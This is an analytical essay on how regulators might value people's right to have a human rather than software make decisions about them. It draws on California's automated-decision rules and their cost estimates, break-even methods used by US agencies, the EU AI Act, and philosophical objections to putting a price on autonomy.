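The agency commissioned *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) from a group of economists. They assumed that complying with the rules on automated decisions would take a software developer four to six hours a day for 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, that comes to $21,874 to $32,810 per business. They did not know how many businesses would be affected, so they averaged three scenarios, in which a quarter, half or all of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law had to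 comply. This gave a cost of $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year.

The impact assessment for the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules put a dollar value on only one kind of benefit, a reduction in cybercrime, and attributed all of it to the audits and risk assessments. It described the benefits of the rules on automated decisions in words: better-informed consumers, more control over personal information, less discrimination in hiring, fewer advertisements from low-quality sellers, and protection from personalised prices. According to the agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary*, it could not find the information it needed to quantify the benefits to consumers reliably. According to the state form on which the agency later filed its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the law encourages agencies to put a dollar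 value on benefits but does not specifically require it.

Behnke and colleagues do not list having a person decide among the benefits. They mention human appeal only as one of the exceptions that excuse a business from offering an opt-out. The nearest item on their list is control over personal information, but a borrower can control her data and still have software decide on her loan. Most of the other items are better outcomes, which belong to B in the formula for the value of choosing. The economists never listed d as something the rules might protect, and they did not try to price it.

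In its September 2024 review of the assessment, the California Department of Finance (2024) generally agreed with the method but questioned the projections for tax revenue, investment and jobs. It did not ask about the missing consumer benefits.

### Savings from cybercrime

In the final version, the agency estimated that the whole package would cost $4.8 billion over ten years and bring benefits of $282 billion. The estimated benefits are almost 60 times the costs, but none of them come from the rules on automated decisions. Dropping those rules would have raised the agency's estimate of net benefits.

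The $282 billion is also doubtful. Genest and Williams (2024), two consultants hired by the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, to check the 2024 assessment, found an error in how it projected cybercrime losses (*Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*). Behnke and colleagues divided the total percentage increase from 2016 to 2023 by the number of years, then applied the result as a compound rate. For corporate data breaches, this gave a growth rate of 66% a year instead of the correct 30%. The published rates imply that these losses rose about sixfold over the period, but growth of 66% a year would have multiplied them by 35.

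With the correct rates, the projected losses to California businesses in 2036 fall from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion. Behnke and colleagues multiplied losses by five to allow for unreported crime, then assumed that the package would prevent 12.6% of the total. Applied to the corrected losses, the same steps give savings of about $5.8 billion in 2036 instead of $66.3 billion. Genest and Williams also reject the multiplication by five, because it comes from a figure on ransomware, which caused only 1% of the losses. Without that multiplication, the savings are about $1.2 billion in 2036 and less in earlier years, so the 2024 package would probably not have covered its cost over ten years.

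The agency does not seem to have corrected the error. Its final estimate covers a ten-year period that starts one year later, and the benefit in the last year is $111 billion. That is 67% more than the $66.3 billion in the earlier version, an increase that almost exactly matches the mistaken growth rate for data breaches.

Genest and Williams argue that the costs are wrong too. The assessment leaves out employee benefits such as health insurance, and businesses outside California that sell to Californians. More important for autonomy, it counts the developer's time to add an opt-out to a website, but not the cost of creating and running a non-automated process for each kind of decision that the rules cover. The economists therefore left the human decision out of both the costs and the benefits. The lobby, CalChamber, called the agency's economic analysis "paper-thin" after the board's vote.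 It has an interest in high cost estimates, but anyone can check the arithmetic on growth rates, and businesses would presumably have to pay people to make the decisions.

### Half the cost, and less protection

In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its draft. The National Law Review (2025) reported that this was projected to save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64%. The estimated ten-year cost fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Part of that drop reflects a change in accounting, because the agency decided that existing law already required businesses to follow a recognised security framework and stopped counting some audit hours.

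Most of the changes to the rules on automated decisions were real cuts to their scope. The first draft covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, while the final rules cover only software that replaces one. The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice and behavioural advertising from their coverage. It now expects the rules to affect 5,233 businesses, down from an average of about 30,500 in the 2024 scenarios. The 2024 figures imply a ten-year cost of $2 billion to $3.1 billion for this part of the package. The final figure is $447,719,705, or 9% of the package's total cost.

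People lost a protection in exchange for this saving. Under the first draft, someone whose insurer used software to turn her down might have been able to opt out or appeal, but under the final rules she cannot. Nobody had put a figure on that protection, so removing it did not lower any estimate of benefits. The agency's estimate of total benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, because of cybercrime. Weakening a right will always appear as a saving if an assessment includes only the right's costs.

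### What the unpriced benefits would have to be worth

Break-even analysis calculates how large an unpriced benefit would have to be for a rule's benefits to equal its costs. Officials can then judge whether the benefit is likely to be that large, which is often easier than estimating its size. The agency's documents contain the numbers for this calculation. Behnke and colleagues put the state's population at 39,128,162.

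| | Cost over ten years | Cost per year | Per Californian per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole package | $4.835 billion | $483.5 million | $12.36 |
| Rules on automated decisions | $447.7 million | $44.8 million | $1.14 |

The $12.36 is relevant only to someone who rejects the cybercrime savings altogether. If the package really prevents $282 billion of losses, it would be worthwhile even with no unpriced benefits. The rules on automated decisions have no priced benefits, so their unpriced benefits must total $1.14 for the rules to be worthwhile, but autonomy is only one of those benefits. If less discrimination and better information were worth 80 cents a year to the average Californian, the chance of a human decision would need to be worth only 34 cents.

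In these sums, a dollar in 2037 counts the same as a dollar in 2028. Analysts normally discount later amounts, but doing so makes little difference here. If about a third of the cost falls in the first year, as the 2024 estimates of developer time imply, discounting at 7% a year raises the $1.14 to about $1.24.

The agency did not estimate the cost of extra staff, which matters far more. If each of the 5,233 businesses needed two more employees to decide cases and hear appeals, at $100,000 a year each, the total cost would rise by $1.05 billion a year and the break-even value would rise from $1.14 to about $28 per Californian. The true figure could be much lower, because offering appeals is optional, few people may use them, and existing staff may be able to handle them. But $1.14 is still a minimum, and the actual break-even value depends mostly on the staffing cost.

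The result also depends on how many people are assumed to benefit. Dividing by the whole population makes almost any rule look cheap. A rule that costs $45 million a year comes to little more than a dollar per Californian, but officials who use that figure are assuming that everyone cares a little. If only the 5 million people a year who face a decision covered by the rules benefit, each would have to value the protection at about $9 to justify the cost. If only the 500,000 who most want a person to decide care at all, that rises to about $90. Counting fewer people is not always correct, since those who never use the right may still value it.

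A low break-even value can also mislead when a state adopts one rule after another. Each of 20 rules could pass with a break-even value of about a dollar per person, even if people would pay little more than a dollar each for all 20 together.

### Five cents a visit

The US Department of Justice made a break-even calculation in 2010, when it revised its standards for making buildings accessible to people with disabilities. One requirement was for more clear space around the toilet in single-user toilet rooms, so that people in wheelchairs could move onto it without help. For rooms with doors that open outwards, the costs exceeded the priced benefits by $32.6 million a year. The department estimated that people with the relevant disabilities would use these rooms 677 million times a year. To cover the gap, the unpriced benefits, which included safety, independence and avoiding humiliation,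 would have to be worth just under 5 cents a visit. For rooms with doors that open inwards, they would have to be worth about $2.20 a visit.

The department judged that these benefits were worth much more than 5 cents. It had no survey to support this, but few people would disagree. Independence here is close to decision autonomy, because a person who needs help to use a toilet has to plan her day around when someone else is available.

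This calculation is more convincing than the one for California because the department had a count of visits by the people who would benefit. It subtracted the benefits it could price, then divided the remainder by the number of visits. A similar figure for California would need an estimate of how many automated decisions the rules cover and how often people would ask for a human one. Even then, a right of appeal is a much less definite benefit than a visit to an accessible toilet, because a borrower may never use it, and it may not change anything if she does.

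### A price for preventing abuse

In 2012 the same department issued standards to prevent rape and other sexual abuse in prisons, and this time it used money values. It took one set from the compensation that victims of such crimes receive, and another from a survey that asked American households what they would pay for programmes to reduce crime. For the most serious abuse of an adult, the value was about $480,000 based on compensation and $310,000 based on the survey.

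The department did not know how much abuse its standards would prevent, so it calculated how much they would need to prevent to justify their cost of about $470 million a year. With less serious abuse counted at lower values, the standards would break even if they spared roughly 1,700 people a year from abuse under the higher set of values, or 2,300 under the lower set. The department estimated that more than 200,000 people a year were sexually abused in custody, so a reduction of about 1% would be enough.

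Both calculations rest on the same equation:

unpriced benefit needed = number of times people benefit × value each time

The department started with an estimated number for the toilet rooms and an assumed value for the prisons, then solved for the missing figure in each case. California has neither figure. A survey could supply a value for a human decision, and businesses' records could in time supply the number of opt-outs and appeals.

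The households surveyed for the prison figures were thinking about crime in their own communities, not in prisons, a weakness that any figure for autonomy would share. That focus probably helped the prisoners, who have little money to offer and whom voters might have valued less. The department did not claim to have priced dignity. A 2011 presidential order allowed agencies to discuss human dignity in words when they could not quantify it, and the department treated dignity as a further reason for the standards. The department priced the harm of an assault, which courts had long valued in money, but courts have much less experience of compensating people because a machine made a decision correctly.

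### A minute of human oversight in Europe

The European Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act with the proposed law in April 2021. The Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in lending and hiring. The Commission estimated that this oversight would cost an organisation using such a system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. It described the benefits for fundamental rights, including dignity, but did not estimate their monetary value.

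Unlike the Californian economists, the Commission included the cost of human time. If a lender uses its software on 10,000 applications a year, oversight costs 50 to 80 cents per application, so it breaks even if borrowers value it at that much. But if an employee costs €40 an hour, that pays for only 45 to 72 seconds of their time. This may be enough to monitor the system and stop it when something goes wrong, which is the main purpose of oversight under the Act, but it is not enough to decide on a loan. Even if a borrower would pay €25 for a loan officer's decision, an analyst should not count that €25 as a benefit of the requirement, because the borrower should not expect the requirement to provide such a decision.

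### What US federal guidance asks for

Federal agencies in the United States follow Circular A-4 when they assess the costs and benefits of major rules. The Biden administration's November 2023 revision changed the weight of some benefits by lowering the standard discount rate to 2% and letting analysts count gains for people on low incomes more heavily. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to withdraw that revision and restore the 2003 version, which uses rates of 3% and 7%.

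The restored 2003 text still gives agencies grounds to consider autonomy. It allows a rule to be justified because it protects privacy or allows more personal freedom, even if no market has failed. It tells agencies to express benefits in money where they can. Where they cannot, and the unpriced effects are likely to be important, it tells them to carry out a break-even (or "threshold") analysis.

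The circular also accepts surveys as a source of values for things that nobody buys or sells, but it asks for evidence that they pass a scope test, and a survey on a right to human decisions might well fail one. It says that either willingness to pay or willingness to accept can be correct, depending on who holds the right to begin with, and that analysts usually prefer willingness to pay because it is easier to measure.

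Circular A-4 does not bind California, which has its own requirements. Under the circular, a federal agency with the same rules and the same lack of data would have been expected to calculate a figure like the $1.14 and, where possible, explain which unpriced benefits mattered most and why. To do that, it would first have had to decide whether having a person make the decision was one of those benefits.

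## Whether a price for autonomy belongs in cost-benefit analysis

Officials who count a human decision among a rule's benefits must still choose whether to price it. Carson points out that governments value an effect implicitly even when nobody prices it. Analysts who leave it out of the totals treat it as worth nothing, while lawmakers who ban whatever causes it, regardless of the cost, treat preventing it as worth any amount.

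### Some number or none

Autonomy is more likely to be counted as zero, because compliance costs are easier to estimate. When California narrowed its rules on automated decisions, the accounts included the savings to businesses but not the lost protection. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) reports that US agencies' analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and that some quantify no benefits at all. Robinson, who has assessed policies for over 40 years, cannot say how much of this is due to a lack of data, time or training, and how much to officials' fear of undermining a policy they favour.

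A published figure also gives opponents something to check. The business lobby's consultants found the error in California's cybercrime estimate by redoing the arithmetic, and they could not have checked a general statement that autonomy is important in the same way. Preparing a survey can also be useful, because researchers have to describe exactly what a policy would do. The Exxon Valdez study set out a plan for preventing another spill, and the US Coast Guard adopted a version of it. According to Carson, who led the study, escort tugs had taken control of tankers in trouble four times by 2012. But the plan drew heavily on an older risk assessment, so the survey deserves only part of the credit.

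Diamond and Hausman think having no number is better than using one from contingent valuation. They believe people have no preferences about such goods to measure, and if so, the resulting figure will only look like information. They also reject the idea that leaving out the figure means ignoring the good. Hausman recalls that they described the choice as relying on Congress with a survey or without one. California offers some support for this, since its privacy agency adopted the rules on automated decisions without pricing any of their benefits.

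Hausman also recommends other kinds of evidence, such as what it would cost to restore a habitat after environmental damage. The equivalent for lending would be the cost of bringing back loan officers. But if a loan officer's time costs $50 per application, a borrower may still value having a human decide at $5 or $500. Carson similarly objects that the habitat method has no direct link to what the public wants. Taken to an extreme, it would let someone destroy every wetland in San Francisco Bay and restore some prairie in Nebraska instead.

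Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012) returned to the question in *From Exxon to BP*, after nearly two decades of further research. They approach it by asking which tests of validity a survey should pass. Carson reports their point that people can reasonably demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, once economists take time into account. A borrower who is unsure how good lending software will become may offer little today for the right to a loan officer, because she can wait and see. The same uncertainty might lead her to demand a lot for giving up that right permanently.

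Defenders also note that the supposed faults of surveys appear in real purchases. *Anomalies or Expected Behaviors?* (Lades, Zawojska and colleagues, 2022) matches most of them to similar behaviour outside surveys. For example, shoppers overlook taxes added at the till, much as respondents overlook parts of a scenario. This is a good reply to anyone who trusts market data and dismisses surveys, but it does less to show that either produces a sound value. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2016), who are critics but less dismissive than Hausman, agree with the method's defenders that the debate is still open.

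Whether a doubtful number is better than none depends on how often it would mislead officials and on what they would do without it. Suppose a government considers many rules, each costing $20 per household. Half are worth $30 to the average household and half are worth $5. If officials reject every rule because its benefit has no price, households neither gain nor lose. A survey with a severe embedding effect might value every rule at $30. Officials would then adopt them all, and households would lose an average of $2.50 per rule. Households would gain from the use of a survey only if it classified each kind of rule correctly more than 60% of the time.

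But officials may not reject every rule. If they can identify the good rules 70% of the time by their own judgement, they will do worse by following a survey that is right 65% of the time. Tests of surveys cannot settle this part of the dispute, because they do not measure how well officials judge without them.

### Whether autonomy and money can be compared

Some philosophers would object even to a perfectly reliable survey. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better, but they are not equally good. One sign of this is that slightly improving one option does not settle the choice. Suppose a borrower cannot decide between keeping her right to a loan officer and taking $500. If the two were equally good, $510 should persuade her. If she is still undecided at $510, and at $600, there may be no exact sum at which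 she would be indifferent.

This objection counts against a single figure more than against a range. The same borrower may be sure she would refuse $50 and accept $5,000. If abolishing the right would save $20 per borrower, an analyst does not need to know whether she would accept $500, because the saving is less than the $50 she would refuse.

Raz also argued that refusing to trade something can be part of valuing it. A woman offered money to spend a month away from her husband may be indignant, because being willing to sell his companionship would show that she did not value it as a wife should. Yet she might take a well-paid job that keeps her away just as long. People likewise accept jobs with less independence and higher pay without feeling that they have sold their freedom. They can weigh autonomy against money when both are part of a larger choice, even if they would find a direct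 offer insulting. This is a reason to prefer evidence from jobs and choice experiments to surveys that ask people to name their price.

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that goods differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. For example, people can value a car as something to use, but they should value a person with respect. On this view, putting any price on a person's right to decide expresses the wrong attitude toward that right.

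The best reply to Anderson's objection is that governments cannot avoid the trade-off. If they require lenders to employ reviewers, those people cannot do other work, and officials can use a figure to help decide how many reviewers to require without inviting anyone to buy or sell the right. But a parliament that spends $50 million on courts has not set a price at which it would close them, whereas in a cost-benefit total a large enough cost can outweigh any benefit. The objection is therefore much stronger against using the total to decide whether people have a right than against using a figure to decide how to provide it.

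Pricing choices one at a time can also miss their combined effect on autonomy. Raz thought an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, not every possible option. A woman who lets software choose her lender may still have all the autonomy she needs. If software also decides where she works and lives, she may not, even if she would have paid only a few dollars to keep each choice.

### Consumers and citizens

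The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) that people judge differently as citizens than as consumers. He asked students about a ski resort that Disney wanted to build in a California wilderness. Many would have enjoyed skiing there, but the students overwhelmingly opposed building it. Similarly, a borrower may choose a lender that uses only software because it is quick. She may still vote for a law that guarantees human review, because as a citizen she is judging how lenders should treat people.

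A contingent valuation survey that asks people to vote on a law and a tax does address them as citizens. But analysts then convert the votes into dollar amounts and add them up, which can reverse the result. Suppose 70 people in a town of 100 support human review and would pay $10 each for it, while the other 30 would pay $40 each to prevent it. The supporters would win a vote, but a cost-benefit analysis would favor the opponents, by $1,200 to $700.

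Economists can reply that strength of feeling matters, and that a majority who barely care should not impose heavy losses on a minority. This is persuasive if the minority would face long delays, but less so if both sides are stating a view about what lenders owe the people they refuse, because a moral view is not more correct when its holder can pay more for it.

Amartya Sen raised a different problem in a 1995 article on environmental valuation and the market analogy. A person who buys a shirt gets it whatever other people pay, but whether her contribution helps save a species depends on what everyone else contributes, so she cannot sensibly say what she would pay without knowing what they will do. Researchers can largely meet this objection by telling survey respondents that every household will pay the same tax and that the law will pass only if enough people support it.

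Analysts also have to decide whether to count people's concern for others. Suppose a rule requiring human review is worth $25 to a borrower but adds $30 to the cost of her loan, and her neighbour would pay $10 for her to have the review. Counting his $10 brings the benefits to $35, which makes the rule seem worthwhile. But if he only wants her to be better off, he should oppose the rule, because it costs her more than it is worth to her. His $10 belongs in the total only if he wants humans to make such decisions whatever the borrower prefers. In that case he holds a moral view, of the kind that Sagoff thinks nobody should settle by adding up money.

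### Whose money counts

Suppose two borrowers care equally about having a person assess them, and each would pay 0.05% of her yearly income for it. That is $60 for the one who earns $120,000 and $15 for the one who earns $30,000. If there were only enough reviewers for one of two districts, a standard cost-benefit analysis would favor the richer one.

The gap between what rich and poor people would pay may be smaller in practice. Carson argues that willingness to pay for public goods should usually rise much less steeply with income than demand would if people could buy as much of them as they liked. But even a modest gap matters when most of the people facing automated decisions are poor, as with welfare claimants.

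Analysts can correct for income by weighting each person's answer. The withdrawn 2023 version of the US federal guidance suggested a formula for this:

weight = (median income ÷ person's income)^1.4

With a median income of $60,000, the poorer borrower's weight is 2.64 and the richer one's is 0.38. Their answers then count as about $40 and $23, so the poorer borrower's answer now counts for more. The exponent of 1.4 reflects an estimate of how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and a different estimate would change the result. Even without weights, agencies could at least report who gains and who loses, but Robinson notes that they often don't.

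A simpler method is to use the same value for everyone, as US agencies generally do for reductions in the risk of death. The average for the two borrowers is $37.50. This stops the rich from counting for more, but it can harm the poor if they have to pay. If human review adds $30 to the cost of each loan, the poorer borrower gains $7.50 in the analysis but loses $15 by her own valuation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection to uniform values for the risk of death. The objection does not apply if the lender's shareholders or richer taxpayers bear the cost.

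### Dignity in dollars or in words

From 2009 to 2012, Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), he recommends break-even analysis when agencies cannot put a value on an important benefit. An agency may not know what dignity is worth, but it may know that a rule would be justified if dignity were worth at least five cents a visit. On this approach, the problem is largely a lack of information, and officials can often make a good decision without it.

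Rachel Bayefsky argues in *Dignity as a Value in Agency Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2014) that willingness to pay is the wrong way to measure dignity, so a better survey would not help. She says agencies should instead explain in words how a rule affects people's dignity, and weigh that against the costs.

Both approaches are meant to make agencies take dignity seriously, and both can fail through vagueness. An agency could say that almost any rule "promotes dignity". It is more useful to say that software refuses loans to 100,000 people a year, that many of them have irregular incomes, and that they cannot explain this to anyone. Officials need the same description for a break-even analysis, since they cannot judge whether a benefit is worth $8 unless they know what the benefit is. Bayefsky's approach is better suited to benefits that people would find it degrading to price. Its weakness is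 that two officials can read the same description, reach opposite conclusions and have no way to find out where they differ.

### When people come to care less about choosing

All these approaches assume that an official can find out what people care about. But people who rely on AI may come to care less about deciding for themselves. Suppose a woman who manages her own money would pay $40 a year to keep doing so. She then gets an AI assistant that makes her financial decisions, and a year later she would pay only $10 to make them herself again.

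The fall from $40 to $10 may have little to do with her tastes. B, the instrumental part, will have fallen if the assistant has proved better than she expected or if she has lost the skill to manage without it. To set this aside, suppose she believes at both times that she and the assistant decide equally well. The $40 and the $10 are then both values of d, the intrinsic part.

A law to preserve her choice that cost $25 a year per person would pass a cost-benefit test before she gets the assistant and fail it a year later, even if both surveys were accurate. A government that waited would conclude that there was little worth protecting, partly because of its own delay.

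Standard welfare economics, as Lades and colleagues describe it, assumes that people are the best judges of their own well-being, have coherent and stable preferences, and choose what they think will benefit them. Because her preferences have changed, these assumptions do not determine which answer to use. The table shows what different theories of welfare imply.

| What makes her life go well | What the analyst should count |
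|---|---|
| Getting what she wants when the government decides | $40 a year if it decides before she gets the assistant, $10 if it decides a year later |
| Getting what she wants at each point in her life | $40 for the first year, $10 for each later year |
| Getting what she would want if she were well informed and free from manipulation | $10 if experience taught her that managing money is a chore, closer to $40 if the assistant talked her out of caring |
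| Feeling happy | Neither sum, but any change in how she feels |
| Having important freedoms and abilities | Neither sum, because she has lost the same freedom even if she no longer minds |

The choice of theory makes a large difference over time. If she goes without the decisions for five years, the loss is $200 at her original valuation, but $80 if the analyst uses what she would pay at the start of each year.

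The third view is the most intuitively appealing because it separates learning from what the philosopher Jon Elster called adaptive preferences, which he illustrated with the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. But learning and adaptation can look the same to an observer. A researcher could let the woman make her own decisions again for three months and then repeat the question. If she still offered $10, she would probably have learned that she does not enjoy making them. If she offered $40, she may have answered lower before because she was out of practice, but the three months might also have created a new attachment.

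The timing of a survey can affect people's answers even without a lasting change in their preferences. Lades and colleagues cite a study by He and Zhang in which people's willingness to pay for cleaner air depended on how polluted it was on the day of the survey. Similarly, a survey on human decisions might produce a higher figure in a week when an AI scandal was in the news.

Preferences also don't necessarily move in the direction the example assumes. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed representative samples of about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and again in mid-2023, after ChatGPT launched. They asked who should make seven kinds of decision, including decisions about loans, hiring and medical diagnosis.

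| Preferred way to decide, averaged over the seven decisions | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a person checking | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A person, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A person alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

A change like this could noticeably affect an average value. If people who want a person alone to decide would pay $50 for that and everyone else would pay $10, the average would rise from about $17 to $20 in 17 months, even though the amount each group would pay stayed the same.

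The survey does not show that using AI makes people value autonomy more. Fewer than half of the respondents in 2023 had tried ChatGPT, and only 15% used it regularly. Baumann and colleagues suggest that news reports about AI's errors and biases contributed, which would be a change in B. They did not ask about money, and most of the decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner, were not ones the respondents would make themselves. The second survey is more than three years old, and AI has since become much more capable and more widely used.

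Belief in AI's powers can change people's choices without changing what they want. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments in which 1,305 people could take two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The prediction was already fixed, so taking both boxes always earned a dollar more than taking only the second. Yet between 41% and 45% of participants took only the second box, compared with 15% to 26% when a random device had filled it.

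No AI had predicted anything. Participants who gave up the dollar seem to have reasoned that if they took only the second box, the AI would have predicted it and the $3 would be there. Some philosophers defend this reasoning, but it favours leaving the dollar only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, and participants in the main experiment estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average. In another experiment, 31% still left the dollar in the fifth round, after the AI had wrongly predicted each time that they would take both boxes.

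An economist who inferred preferences from these choices would conclude that two in five people would rather not have an extra dollar. Participants' explanations suggest instead that the prediction changed how they reasoned. A borrower who thinks her assistant already knows which loan she will pick might similarly see little point in comparing loans, and so seem to place no value on choosing. But the task was artificial, and Naito and Shirado recorded people's choices and explanations, not which options they considered. In imagined everyday situations, a human expert's predictions had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's, so the problem is not specific to AI.

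Researchers could test whether delegation itself changes what people want by giving an AI assistant to 500 people chosen at random from a group of 1,000. After a year, they would use the indifference method to measure how much each of the 1,000 would pay to choose for themselves. If the people with assistants would pay less, that would be evidence that delegating had reduced d. Officials would still have to decide which group's valuation to use.

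### Four ways to use a figure

Suppose a rule on human review costs $20 per household and prevents $12 of harm from errors and discrimination. Officials could account for autonomy in the decision in four ways.

| Form | Result in the example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Headline benefit | Autonomy is worth $10, so the rule passes by $2 | A reliable average for this right, without expected outcomes |
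| Sensitivity range | Autonomy is worth $3 to $25, so the rule fails by $5 or passes by up to $17 | Defensible limits, and an explanation of what separates them |
| Break-even threshold | The rule passes if autonomy is worth at least $8 | Good estimates of costs and other benefits, and a clear description of what people gain |
| Right outside the calculation | People get human review, and officials look for the cheapest way to provide it | A legal or political decision that people are entitled to it, and the cost of each way to provide it |

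Counting autonomy as a headline benefit requires the most evidence. The survey would have to be consequential, keep B at zero and pass an adding-up test with related rights. Somebody would also have to decide who initially holds the right. A repeat survey a year or two later should give a similar answer. US agencies also need clearance from the White House budget office before they can survey the public, and Robinson thinks the government should make this process significantly easier.

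A sensitivity range is easier to defend if each end has a meaning. An analyst could report that $3 is what people would pay for the right to human review after a year with an AI assistant, and $25 is what they would demand to give it up beforehand. Taking $10 and adding or subtracting half would instead suggest a precision that nobody has. Readers who think people are already entitled to human review would know to look at the $25 figure. The range shows that whether to adopt the rule in the example depends more on entitlement and timing than on sampling error, though it does not settle the question.

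To use the break-even threshold, officials only have to judge whether $8 is too much, not put a value on autonomy. This is easier when the threshold is extreme. Most officials would agree at 8 cents or $800, but at $8 they may approve the rules they already liked. They should therefore publish their reasons and add up the thresholds of related rules they have already approved.

Setting a right outside the calculation fits Raz's and Anderson's objections best, and governments already do this with some rights. They provide fair trials, for example, without asking whether each defendant values the trial at more than it costs. Economists can still compare ways of protecting the right. If reviewing every refusal costs $20 per household and reviewing only those that applicants contest costs $6, the second is better value, provided that applicants know they can contest a refusal and find it easy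 to do so. But officials still have to decide how thorough a review must be. An hour with a senior loan officer protects the right better than ten minutes with a junior one, and at some point officials will have to weigh a little more protection against its cost.

### Counting people who would rather not choose

Some people would pay to avoid a decision, as about a quarter of participants did in the lottery experiments, so a right to decide can be worth more than a duty to decide. The break-even threshold changes depending on whether people have the right or the duty.

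Suppose a rule costs $3,000 and affects 1,000 people, of whom 540 want to make a decision themselves, 270 would pay $6 each to avoid making it, and 190 don't care. If people can decide or delegate as they wish, the rule breaks even if the 540 value deciding at $5.56 each. If everyone has to decide, the 540 must value it at $8.56 each, because their gains also have to cover the $1,620 in losses to the 270 who would rather not decide.

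Even an optional rule can burden people. If being asked whether to delegate bothers each of the 270 people as much as losing $1, the rule is worth $270 less. A default can reduce this burden, but officials have to choose it carefully because many people will never change it.

The same applies to human review. Some borrowers may prefer software because they would be embarrassed to explain their debts to a loan officer. A survey that records only zero or positive amounts will miss this preference and overstate the value of a rule requiring every applicant to see a person. Researchers should ask anyone who votes against the rule whether they would still oppose it if it cost nothing, and how much they would pay to prevent it.

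If a government treats a human decision as a right, it need not subtract the preferences of people who don't want to use that right. A person who would rather not vote does not reduce anyone else's claim to a vote, but she has reason to object to a law that fines her for not voting. A borrower who is happy with software has a similar reason to object to a law that makes her wait for a loan officer.
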